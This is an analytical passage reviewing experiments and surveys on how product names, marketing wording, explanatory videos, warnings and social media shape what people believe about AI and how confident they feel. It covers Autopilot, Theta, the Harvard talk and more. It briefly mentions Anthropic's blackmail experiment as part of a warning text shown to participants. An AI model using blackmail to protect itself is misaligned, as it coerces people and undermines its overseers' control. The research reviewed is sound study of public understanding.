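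That is evidence against the popular idea that AI pushes people up the "Dunning-Kruger curve" by letting beginners produce expert-looking work. Koch argues that AI flattens the curve instead, because everyone's output improves and everyone judges themselves by their output. The curve may also look flatter because, when most people repeat ChatGPT's answers, their scores depend more on ChatGPT than on their own skill, which leaves smaller differences in skill to detect. Koch acknowledges that the direct evidence comes from a narrow range of tasks.

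This doesn't mean that the low scorers were well informed. In the first law-school study, the lowest-scoring group solved 10.8 problems on average but thought they had solved 15.3. Luck can exaggerate that gap, but it can't explain an average overestimate across all participants, because good and bad luck cancel out. The average for the whole sample is therefore better evidence of overconfidence than the gap among the lowest scorers. By that measure, people overestimated their performance on logic problems and judged it about right on AI videos.

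### Farmers' facts and politics

Overconfidence also varies between topics unrelated to AI. *Do opinion leaders know more?* asked 2,022 people in Germany to judge nine statements about agriculture. It classified 1,045 (52%) as overconfident, 579 (29%) as underconfident and the other 398 as acceptably calibrated. About 70% thought they had scored higher than half the German population. According to the study, this fits the Dunning-Kruger pattern but isn't enough to establish it.

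The results for students of politics were very different. *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* (Dolan, 2025) reports on research by Alexander Hall and Kevin Smith at the University of Nebraska. Between 2018 and 2023, 1,985 students took a 42-question test on American government and rated their knowledge of politics from 0 to 10. They got about 60% of the questions right, a D-minus or a fail by usual American college standards, and on average they rated their knowledge modestly.

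About a third of the students happened to take the test before they rated themselves. Hall and Smith expected this to lower their ratings, but it made no clear difference, apparently because the ratings were already low. As Hall summarized it, people asked what they know about politics are likely to say "not much".

One way the study calculated overconfidence was to divide students into fifths by test score and again by self-rating, then subtract one from the other. This method would miss overconfidence that all the students shared equally, because overrating themselves by the same amount would not change which fifths they were in. The modest self-ratings are better evidence, but they depend on the scale. A rating of 10 meant feeling able to run a presidential campaign, so a student could be quite sure of their knowledge and still choose 5.

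Hall and Smith think the wording of the question explains why so many other studies find overconfidence. People who have just finished a test tend to assume they did better than average, whereas people who think about a whole subject are reminded of how much there is to know. This would fit the results from the law-school problems and the Finnish pupils. It doesn't fit Northeastern University's survey, in which 68% of the Americans agreed that they understood how AI works, which is also a broad subject. But agreeing with a statement takes less confidence than choosing a high number, and AI may feel more familiar than government to people who use it every day.

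People who say they know little about a subject can still be certain of specific false beliefs about it. Someone might rate their knowledge of AI at 2 out of 10 because they can't write software and don't follow the news about new models, yet have no doubt that a chatbot looks up its answers. That belief may seem too obvious to them to count as knowledge.

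## Does marketing language change what people believe about AI?

Surveys can identify people who confidently hold false beliefs, but only an experiment can show that a company's words caused those beliefs. Driver-assistance systems are a good first case because anyone can check a driver's beliefs about them against the manual. On suitable roads, these systems steer, keep to a set speed and hold a distance from the car ahead, but the driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

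### What drivers hear in "Autopilot"

In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by US car insurers, surveyed 2,005 American drivers by telephone about five systems then on sale (Teoh, *What's in a name?*, 2020). The drivers were told only the systems' names, not the makes of car. Each driver answered questions about two of the names, chosen at random.

IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of people who heard the name "Autopilot", which Tesla uses, thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four system names. For Autopilot, 6% thought it would be safe to nap, compared with 3% for the other systems. Tesla's manual describes Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature".

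About 800 randomly assigned drivers heard each name, so the name almost certainly caused the gap of at least 15 points. But some drivers will have recognised Autopilot from news about Tesla, though the interviewers never mentioned the company, so the survey measured the combined effect of the word and its reputation. The name also can't explain most of the error, since up to a third of drivers gave the same wrong answer about systems with plainer names.

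A name can also make people underestimate a system. Cadillac designed Super Cruise, one of the other four systems, to let drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, but at least two-thirds of the people who heard the name did not say that doing so was safe.

AAA, an American motoring organisation, found that 40% of 1,003 US drivers expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion*. The survey had no comparison group that heard plainer names, so it shows that the mistake is common but not how much the names contribute to it. In *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, drivers rated 13 terms by how much of the driving each implied the human would do and how much the car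 would do. Several terms implied a different split from the one in their technical definitions.

"Self-driving" is less ambiguous. The law article *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* (2025) argues that developers, including Tesla, and regulators broadly agree that the term is accurate only for a system whose user doesn't need to pay attention. That fits the California ruling that Tesla's marketing was deceptive.

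IIHS later surveyed about 600 owners who regularly used one of three partially automated driving systems. It reported in *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. If the systems' names were the main cause, Autopilot users should have been the most comfortable doing so.

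IIHS suggested that design and marketing both contributed. Super Cruise lets drivers keep their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television commercials showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song. The owners also differed in age, for example. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. Because people chose their own cars, the survey can't separate the effect of the commercials from the effect of driving the car or from differences between buyers.

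### One car, two names

A better test is to give one system two names. Researchers did this for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), with 90 drivers who had never used this kind of technology. Half learned to use "AutonoDrive" and half "DriveAssist", from a booklet, a video or a demonstration on the road. Both were Super Cruise, in a Cadillac whose logos the researchers had covered.

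The researchers adapted the training from Cadillac's guide and a marketing brochure. Neither version contained anything false or left out important safety information, but they differed in more than the name. The AutonoDrive materials stressed what the system could do and showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, while the DriveAssist materials stressed its limits and showed the driver with her hands in her lap, near the wheel. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded energetic until he came to the limitations, which he read quickly in a flat voice.

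AAA (2020) published some of the differences between the two groups:

| | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly believed the system could avoid a car moving into it from the side | 42% | 4% |
| Wrongly believed it could slow down by itself on a tight curve | 56% | 27% |
| Would feel more comfortable eating while driving | 65% | 27% |
| Would feel more comfortable using a handheld phone | 45% | 13% |

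Each group had about 45 people, so 42% and 4% are roughly 19 people and 2 people. The sample is small, but a gap that wide would very rarely occur by chance. All the training materials had explicitly said that the system could not avoid vehicles at its sides, so the 19 people came away with a false belief shortly after reading or hearing the correct fact.

This experiment also came close to measuring confidence. Participants could answer that the system "definitely will" or "probably will" cope with a situation, that it probably or definitely won't, or that they had no idea. The AutonoDrive group expressed more faith in the system for all eight possible collisions on the questionnaire. But the researchers compared the whole spread of answers, so the result doesn't separate people who became surer from people who changed their minds.

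The training confused people about some things, but 88 of the 90 participants knew they had to watch the road and be ready to steer or brake at all times. The groups differed on only one of 17 questions about how to operate the system and read its signals.

The participants then drove about 31 miles on a highway with a researcher beside them. The AutonoDrive group spent more of the drive with their hands off the wheel, which Super Cruise allows. They were also more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond when the system unexpectedly handed back control. *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System*, a journal article on the experiment, reports that most of the differences in expectations persisted after the drive. Drivers on a quiet highway have little chance to discover that the car won't steer away from a vehicle beside it.

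The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety describes a German driving-simulator study that had a similar result with a more automated car. People whose introductory material promoted trust looked away from the road for longer than those whose material discouraged trust. They also reacted more slowly when the car handed over control in a dangerous situation, and were more likely to crash.

### Machine, tool or companion

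In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short video could change what kind of thing people think a chatbot is.

Researchers made three videos, each just under five minutes long. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as potential companions with intentions of their own. These presentations drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people can explain a complex thing by its mechanism, by its purpose or by treating it as if it had intentions. The videos differed only in the section that presented the models in one of these ways, and shared the same introduction, conclusion, narrator and account of how models learn from data.

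In November 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or no video. The participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, to what extent language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

| Average rating | Companion video | All other participants |
|---|---|---|
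| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as reasoning or knowing things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions or free will | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each but did not change the physiological ones. The overall difference was 0.36 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations, judging from the confidence intervals that Chen and colleagues give. If you picked one companion viewer and one other participant at random, the companion viewer would have the higher average rating about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the video had no effect.

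The effect remained when the researchers left out the 5 of the 40 capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers did more than repeat what they had just heard.

It is harder to tell whether these viewers became misinformed. Their average rating for emotional capacities was still near the bottom of the scale, so most of them still doubted that language models have them. Many of the cognitive items have no agreed answer, because "knowing" and "reasoning" have both narrow and rich meanings. A language model does perform computations, so a viewer who raised their rating on that item may have moved closer to the truth.

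The machine and tool videos did not change beliefs about mental capacities, so explaining how a model generates text did not make people see less of a mind in it. But people who watched either video felt more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.15 for machines and 5.39 for tools, against 4.70 with no video). The machine video also made people feel more positive about language models in general.

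Trust in the models' output was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31). Critics of anthropomorphic language fear that people will trust a machine too much if they see a mind in it, but these results don't show that effect. People may trust a good tool more than a friend for facts.

Five minutes of video also apparently made people more confident about AI's mental capacities, which experts still dispute. Participants who had watched any of the three videos reported more confidence in their ratings of these capacities than those who had watched none (4.95 against 4.47). The ratings, averaged across the three videos, did not differ significantly from the no-video group's.

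### Agreeing with Theta

Nine months later Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and 10 of the 40 capacities. The companion video had much the same effect as before. This time the researchers also tested whether the videos changed how people used a chatbot's answers.

Each participant answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question came with a reply from "Theta", a made-up system whose replies came from an OpenAI model. Half the replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by stating that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is banned.

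People chose the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the video they had watched made no significant difference:

| Video | Agreed with Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

Contradictions within a reply mattered much more. Across all groups, agreement fell from 85% when a reply was consistent to 62% when it contradicted itself. Among those who had watched the machine video, it fell further, from 87% to 57%, so describing chatbots as machines may make people more alert. But it helped only when the mistake was visible in the reply. People couldn't tell a consistent false answer from a true one, and agreed with Theta at least as often when it was wrong.

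Using Theta's answers also weakened some of the videos' effects. In the companion group, participants who rated the cognitive capacities after the questions gave an average of 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who rated them first. The drop was similar among participants who watched the tool video. Theta gave bad answers to many of the eight questions, which is an unusually poor introduction to a chatbot, so ordinary use might not have this effect.

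### The same articles with different verbs

The companion video made a claim about what language models are. Much of the criticism of marketing is about the subtler habit of writing that a model "thinks" or "decides" in an otherwise accurate text. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested that habit on its own in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*

Between January and May 2026, researchers ran an experiment with 815 Americans, 718 of whom read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Each set of articles came in two versions with the same substance. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers changed the verbs or rewrote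 sentences to describe people using the system instead of the system acting by itself.

Before and after reading the articles, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good or bad for society. The 815 participants included only people who got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right, so they had read the articles with some care.

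To analyse the answers, Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors. An ordinary significance test can report that it found no effect, but that could mean there is none or that the study was too small to find it. A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses directly:

Bayes factor for no effect = probability of the data if there is no effect ÷ probability of the data if there is one

A factor of 7 means that the results were seven times as likely if the text had no effect as if it had one. The probability that the text had no effect depends on both this factor and what one believed beforehand. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the chance of no effect at about 88%. Someone who had started out 10 to 1 in favour of an effect should still lean slightly towards one. Factors between a third and 3 usually count as inconclusive.

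The calculation also requires an assumption about how large the effect would be if it existed. Hou and colleagues tried half and one and a half times their main assumed size and got generally similar results. Evidence for no effect still can't rule out an effect much smaller than the sizes they considered.

When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect from anthropomorphic language on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven measures and was inconclusive on five. There was weak evidence of an effect on the question about teachers, but one weak result among 13 could easily occur by chance.

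Participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot in their own words, before and after reading. Those who had read about language models that "think" were no more likely to start using such language. If people do pick up wording from articles, it takes more than one sitting.

### A text that did change minds

To check whether half an hour of reading could change people's views at all, Hou and colleagues gave the other 97 participants a set of texts that they called "Doomsday". It combined excerpts from an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of its blackmail experiment.

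These readers came to see AI's effect on society as more negative (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and became less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37).

The second result is less secure than it looks because the researchers, to avoid repetition, asked about different aspects of testing before and after. For example, they first asked whether testing could eliminate flaws, and later whether it could prevent unexpected outcomes. People might have given lower answers the second time without reading anything. The comparison of anthropomorphic and plain articles doesn't have this problem, because both groups answered the same questions in the same order. The result on society doesn't have it either, because that question was the same both times.

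Even the warning text changed only some opinions. The evidence favoured no change in whether people blamed users or developers for harm, or in how much they expected AI to replace human work. The result on loss of human control, a central theme of such warnings, was inconclusive. Other studies have measured the effects of warnings in more detail, but this one showed that Hou and colleagues' method could detect a large shift.

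### Calling it AI or something else

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, collected ten labels that researchers use for software that makes decisions or helps people make them. They included "artificial intelligence", "computer program", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model".

In the first of two experiments, 397 people each saw one term. They rated it on properties such as complexity and competence, and judged how well it would do 13 tasks compared with a human, from predicting the weather to evaluating job interviews. In the second, 622 people read a short story about an employee called Chris. Depending on the version, a system assigned Chris maintenance work in a factory or judged his performance from recordings of his customer calls. Within each version, only the term for the system changed, though some participants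 read about a human manager instead.

Langer and colleagues found that the terms used to describe systems affected how people saw them, including how complex they seemed, and how far people trusted them. The researchers point out that anyone describing a system could use this strategically. A company could make the same software seem more or less impressive by choosing a different term for it.

But the participants had little besides the term to go on. Someone who is asked whether "a sophisticated statistical model" can diagnose an illness, and is told nothing else about the model, can only draw on what the phrase brings to mind. The results also date from before ChatGPT, when "artificial intelligence" would have reminded fewer people of a product they used.

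In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two legal advice systems or two drones, and described each in fewer than 80 words. Each of 954 participants saw one product in every pair described in anthropomorphic language and the other in plain language, assigned at random. Participants then said which product they would trust more for themselves, which would give its users better output, or both.

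Participants preferred the anthropomorphic description in 51.0% of the 4,985 choices about personal trust and 50.9% of the 4,968 about output. Neither figure differs significantly from the 50% expected if wording had no effect. The margin of error is about 1.4 points, so a large overall preference for human-like wording is very unlikely.

The exceptions included personal assistants and systems that recommend hobbies or investments, for which people tended to prefer the anthropomorphic descriptions. For a pair of legal products, they favoured human-like wording for one and plain wording for the other. The researchers made many such comparisons, so a few would look significant by chance. The preference for human-like descriptions of assistants is more believable because it appeared in both rounds of the study, even though each round used a different kind of anthropomorphic language.

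Many participants explained their choices by the product's purpose. One was more willing to trust AI with transporting goods than with transporting people, and others picked whichever product could do less damage if it failed. These differences between products may have hidden a small effect of wording. Emily Bender, one of the researchers, has argued for years that the vocabulary of AI misleads people, so the study is very unlikely to have been meant to defend that vocabulary.

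### Why the experiments disagree

Hou and colleagues compared 366 readers of anthropomorphic articles with 352 readers of plain ones, more people than Chen and colleagues had in their first experiment. If the wording had moved answers by 0.4 standard deviations, as the companion video did, a study of that size would almost certainly have detected it, so a small sample does not explain why Hou and colleagues found no effect.

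The simplest explanation is that Chen and colleagues changed the message, while Hou and colleagues changed only its wording. Viewers who are told that a chatbot can be a companion with intentions hear a new claim. Readers who see "think" in an article about mathematics and neural networks may take it as a figure of speech, like saying that a computer "remembers" a password.

The AutonoDrive experiment doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Both groups received the same facts but formed very different beliefs about what the car could do. The narrator emphasized different facts for each group, delivering some with a smile and hurrying through others. Hou and colleagues kept the emphasis of their articles the same, but advertisers seldom do, because they choose which facts to show as well as which verbs to use. The result therefore does little to defend marketing as a whole, though it does count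 against blaming the verbs.

People also seem to lean on wording more when they have less other information:

| Experiment | What varied | What else people had to go on | Clear overall effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh | Product name | Nothing | Yes, for "Autopilot" |
| Langer and colleagues | Term for the system | Nothing, or a short story | Yes |
| Inie and colleagues | Wording of a product description | What the product does | No |
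| Hou and colleagues | Wording of articles | Seven or eight pages of explanation | No |

The table compares different products and different questions, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds, names and slogans would matter most to people who read no further, who are probably a large part of an advertisement's audience.

The studies also asked different questions. Chen and colleagues asked about mental capacities, a topic close to that of the companion video, while Hou and colleagues asked about blame, jobs and safety testing. To affect those answers, the word "thinks" would have to change what readers believe about the model, and that belief would then have to change their views on, say, whether schools need human teachers. The effect could weaken at either step. Something similar happened in Chen and colleagues' study, where the companion video changed beliefs about minds but not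 how often people accepted Theta's answers. Researchers could test this explanation by having people read Hou and colleagues' articles and then rate Chen and colleagues' 40 capacities.

All these experiments measured the effect of a single message, usually within minutes. By 2026 most Americans had been hearing for years that AI "learns", "understands" and "hallucinates". Reading eight more pages of such language may not strengthen a belief people already hold, and eight pages of plain language may be too little to remove it. Hou and colleagues accept that small effects could build up with repeated exposure, but their experiment can't show whether years of such language have had a large effect or none.

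One small piece of evidence counts against a steady build-up. Between November 2024 and August 2025, while AI advertising was growing fast, the average rating of language models' cognitive capacities in Chen and colleagues' two samples fell from 5.58 to 5.22, and the emotional ratings hardly changed. They suggest this was because people were becoming more familiar with the technology. However, the two samples were made up of different people, screened in slightly different ways.

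### Has anyone tested a real advertisement?

None of these experiments compared people who had seen an AI company's actual advertisement with people who hadn't. Some came fairly close. The IIHS survey used real product names, and the AutonoDrive booklet used text and a cover image from a Cadillac brochure. Hou and colleagues' articles included edited versions of an OpenAI announcement of a new model and of explainers by Nvidia and the internet company Cloudflare. Chen and colleagues made their own videos, and Inie and colleagues used invented products.

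Researchers have good reason to write their own materials, since two real advertisements differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. But the experiments then leave out much of what companies pay for, such as music, famous faces and repetition. They also leave out the viewer's knowledge that a company is trying to sell something, and that knowledge might make people more sceptical.

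A test of a real commercial might well find no change in factual beliefs. Google's Super Bowl advertisement, in which a mother and son picture their new home, makes hardly any claim about how Gemini works. A viewer could come away feeling warmer towards chatbots without changing their ideas about them. Researchers could test this by showing the advertisement to half the participants, then asking all of them what a chatbot does with a question and how sure they are of their answer.

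## Do warnings, videos and social media change beliefs, knowledge or only confidence?

Warnings about AI usually make plainer claims than advertisements, so researchers can more easily test what people take from the warnings. But nobody can yet tell whether a forecast of catastrophe is right, so most of these tests measure how worried people are rather than whether they are mistaken.

### Do warnings crowd out other worries?

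Some critics, including Bender and Hanna, argue that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and faked pornography. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in the United Kingdom and the rest were in the United States.

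Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction. Each group's headlines covered one topic, which was existential risk, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people, ratings of the immediate harms should have fallen:

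| Change in ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The fall of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. The published figures for that experiment are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. Headlines like these could therefore distract people a little, but probably not much.

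The critics also worry about governments and funders, and a survey of individuals reveals little about those. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, citing an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Unlike a survey respondent, who can worry about every harm at once, a regulator with ten staff has to choose which ones to address.

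More worry doesn't necessarily lead to action either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them, while jobs, relationships and mental health worked better. Some of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to take AI risk seriously, so they had little reason to dismiss the subject.

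### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke about the book at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an anonymous survey that audience members answered both before and after the event. It asked for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

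Most listeners did not change their answer, even though the median became 20 points more pessimistic. The survey offered seven ranges, and the median moved from one (40% to 60%) to the next (60% to 80%). Of the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one. The mean rose by much less than the median, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

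People who said they had known little about the subject moved most:

| Had heard about the subject before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing.)

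This may not mean that newcomers are easier to persuade, because the survey asked about earlier knowledge only after the event. Someone who has just changed their mind may decide that they can't have known much beforehand. The fall among the experts comes from two people.

The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. Their median answer before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023, though the researchers weren't told to assume that companies would go unimpeded. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the matched results, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been less willing to fill in a second survey.

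The lack of a control group is a more basic problem. Some people would have given a different answer an hour later whatever they had heard, and others may have felt they were expected to give a higher number. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the second possibility and that the audience was self-selected. One of them was also the speaker whose persuasiveness they were measuring.

Unlike most studies of warnings, the survey measured confidence. The share of people who felt "very" or "completely" confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%. Those who had heard only a little about the subject gained 0.80 points on the five-point confidence scale, compared with 0.30 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares note that people who raised their estimates also tended to become surer, and take this as a sign that they had updated their beliefs. A critic could argue instead that an hour's talk made newcomers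 surer about a question that experts can't settle. The survey results can't show which interpretation is right, because there is no correct answer to compare anyone's confidence with.

### An argument about music

For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, polled about 570 Americans in total across four rounds. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something close to it, read one short written argument, and estimated the probability again.

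Of the 500 people in the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rise was 1.3 percentage points.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was presented like the others, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling. It did less than most to raise their estimates, but its results looked much like those of the real arguments. Some of the change in estimates in any survey of this kind therefore has little to do with what people have just read.

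Small changes in presentation also affected people's answers. In the first round, each argument had counterarguments below it, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. People who answered with a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set it to the same number twice.

AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and reading a paragraph on a screen is a much weaker warning than spending an hour with its author. The longer warning text that Hou and colleagues used did make readers more negative about AI's effect on society. Warnings can evidently raise concern, but the 20-point jump at Harvard is a poor guide to their effect on people who hadn't shown an interest in the subject by attending.

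More Americans have come to think of AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the subject, has asked people to list the three events most likely to wipe out humanity within a century. The share who mentioned AI, robots or computers without prompting rose from less than 10% in its early surveys to 34% in the latest. Warnings may have contributed, but so may the arrival of chatbots that hold conversations and write software.

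### Films, influencers and celebrities

Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial in which some people watch an influencer's video about AI, a feature film or a celebrity's appeal and others don't. Campaigners have surveyed people before and after showing them real news reports and videos about AI risk, and concern usually rose. Those surveys have the same weakness as the Harvard survey.

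The experiment closest to a test of films used still images. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) describes this earlier experiment, in which people read a text about AI alongside pictures. Support for AI was highest among those who read about social progress and saw friendly robots, and lowest among those who read about AI getting out of control and saw villains such as Skynet, the system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. The pictures had an effect in combination with the text, so the experiment doesn't show what a film would do by itself.

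Brewer and colleagues also asked 1,936 Americans in March 2020 what first came to mind when they thought of AI. Only 11% mentioned science fiction, and 35 people named *Terminator* or Skynet. About 13% mentioned a danger, such as AI taking over the world or spying on people, and 9% mentioned progress. News coverage that year presented AI more often as progress (55%) than as a danger (33%), so people were not simply repeating the most common message.

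Six months later the researchers interviewed 1,205 of the same people. Those who followed technology news nearly every day had become about 0.3 points more favourable to AI, on a five-point scale, than those who rarely did. How much science fiction people watched made no difference on average.

Interviewing the same people twice is better than a single survey because researchers can account for where each person started. But someone who enjoys technology may both read about it and grow more positive about AI over time, without the reading causing the change. Coverage has also become more negative since 2020, so reading it might now make people like AI less.

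More recent evidence suggests that Americans' choice of news outlets has little to do with how they see AI. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked Americans to rate scientists on qualities such as trustworthiness and caution. They then tested how well people's media habits and political ideology together predicted the ratings:

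| Scientists rated | Year | Differences in ratings that media habits and ideology accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists | 2023 | 49% |
| Scientists in general | 2025 | 38% |
| AI scientists | 2024 | 17% |
| AI scientists | 2025 | 7% |

The researchers had recorded media habits in March 2023, so the data were nearly two years old by 2025. Their age can't be the main reason for the low figure, because the same data still helped predict views of scientists in general.

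A likelier explanation is that AI has not become a partisan issue the way climate change has. Viewers of Fox News and its liberal rivals hear opposite things about the climate, but may hear similar things about AI. If every outlet gave its audience the same false impression of AI, the study's comparison of audiences would not reveal it.

### People who see more about AI also know more

*Bridging the Knowledge Gap in Artificial Intelligence* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a national survey of 965 American adults in which people who came across more information about AI on social media knew more about it, as did people with more education. One would expect the opposite if social media were filling people with false beliefs about AI.

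This counts against the simplest version of the charge, but it doesn't show that people learned anything from the posts. People who are curious about AI follow accounts that discuss it, and the platforms then recommend more. The same people also read articles, try new tools and talk to colleagues, so curiosity could produce both the exposure and the knowledge.

An invented example shows how large the misleading gap could be. Suppose that interested people average 7 out of 10 on a test and everyone else averages 4, and that social media posts have no effect on either group:

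| | See a lot about AI | See little about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in AI (average score 7) | 300 people | 100 people |
| Not interested (average score 4) | 150 people | 450 people |
| Average score of the column | 6.0 | 4.5 |

Heavy viewers score 1.5 points higher than light viewers even though the posts taught them nothing. Even if the posts lowered every heavy viewer's score by a full point, heavy viewers would still score half a point higher. Researchers can adjust for education because they ask about it, but interest in AI is harder to measure well.

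Li and colleagues also studied information elaboration, or thinking over what one has read and connecting it with what one already knows. Social media exposure on its own didn't affect the gap in AI knowledge between people of higher and lower socioeconomic status, but among people who thought more about what they saw, greater exposure went with a smaller gap. Thinking about a post may therefore matter as much as seeing it. However, people who think hard about posts probably think hard about other things too, which could also explain the smaller gap.

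### Time online and feeling informed

Li and colleagues' result concerns tested knowledge, which a larger survey compared with how informed people feel. In *Toward equitable science communication in an algorithmically infused society*, Yang (2023) analysed answers collected from 2,700 American adults in February and March 2020. Respondents marked nine statements about AI as true or false, rated how informed they were about five aspects of it, and reported how much time they spent on each of five platforms.

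The numbers below show how far knowledge rises, in standard deviations, when time on a platform rises by one standard deviation and the other factors stay the same:

| Platform | Tested knowledge | Self-rated knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter (now X) | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| YouTube | 0.03* | 0.14 |
| TikTok | −0.04* | 0.12 |
| Instagram | −0.05* | 0.06 |
| Facebook | −0.01* | 0.02* |

(* Not statistically significant.)

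People who spent more time on YouTube, TikTok or Instagram felt better informed about AI but did not score higher on a knowledge test. Only those who spent more time on Twitter both felt better informed and scored higher. Time on all five platforms together accounted for 7.9% of the variation in self-rated knowledge and 1.0% in test scores.

Part of that contrast could come from the test. Its nine statements, on topics as varied as self-driving cars, bank lending and an executive order by President Trump, measure knowledge only roughly, which makes real relationships look weaker. But even if half of the variation in scores were random, correcting for it would only raise the 1.0% to about 2%.

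This is the closest that survey evidence comes to showing confidence without knowledge, but other explanations are possible. In one of the five self-ratings, people rated how informed they were about the information companies collect on ordinary citizens. Someone who spends hours a day on Instagram may have learned something about this that the test didn't cover. Yang also measured total time on a platform, and in early 2020 little of that time can have gone to videos about AI. That may be why the result differs from that of Li and colleagues, who asked specifically about AI content.

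Because Yang counted "don't know" as a wrong answer, the survey can't say how many heavy users were misinformed, let alone confidently so.

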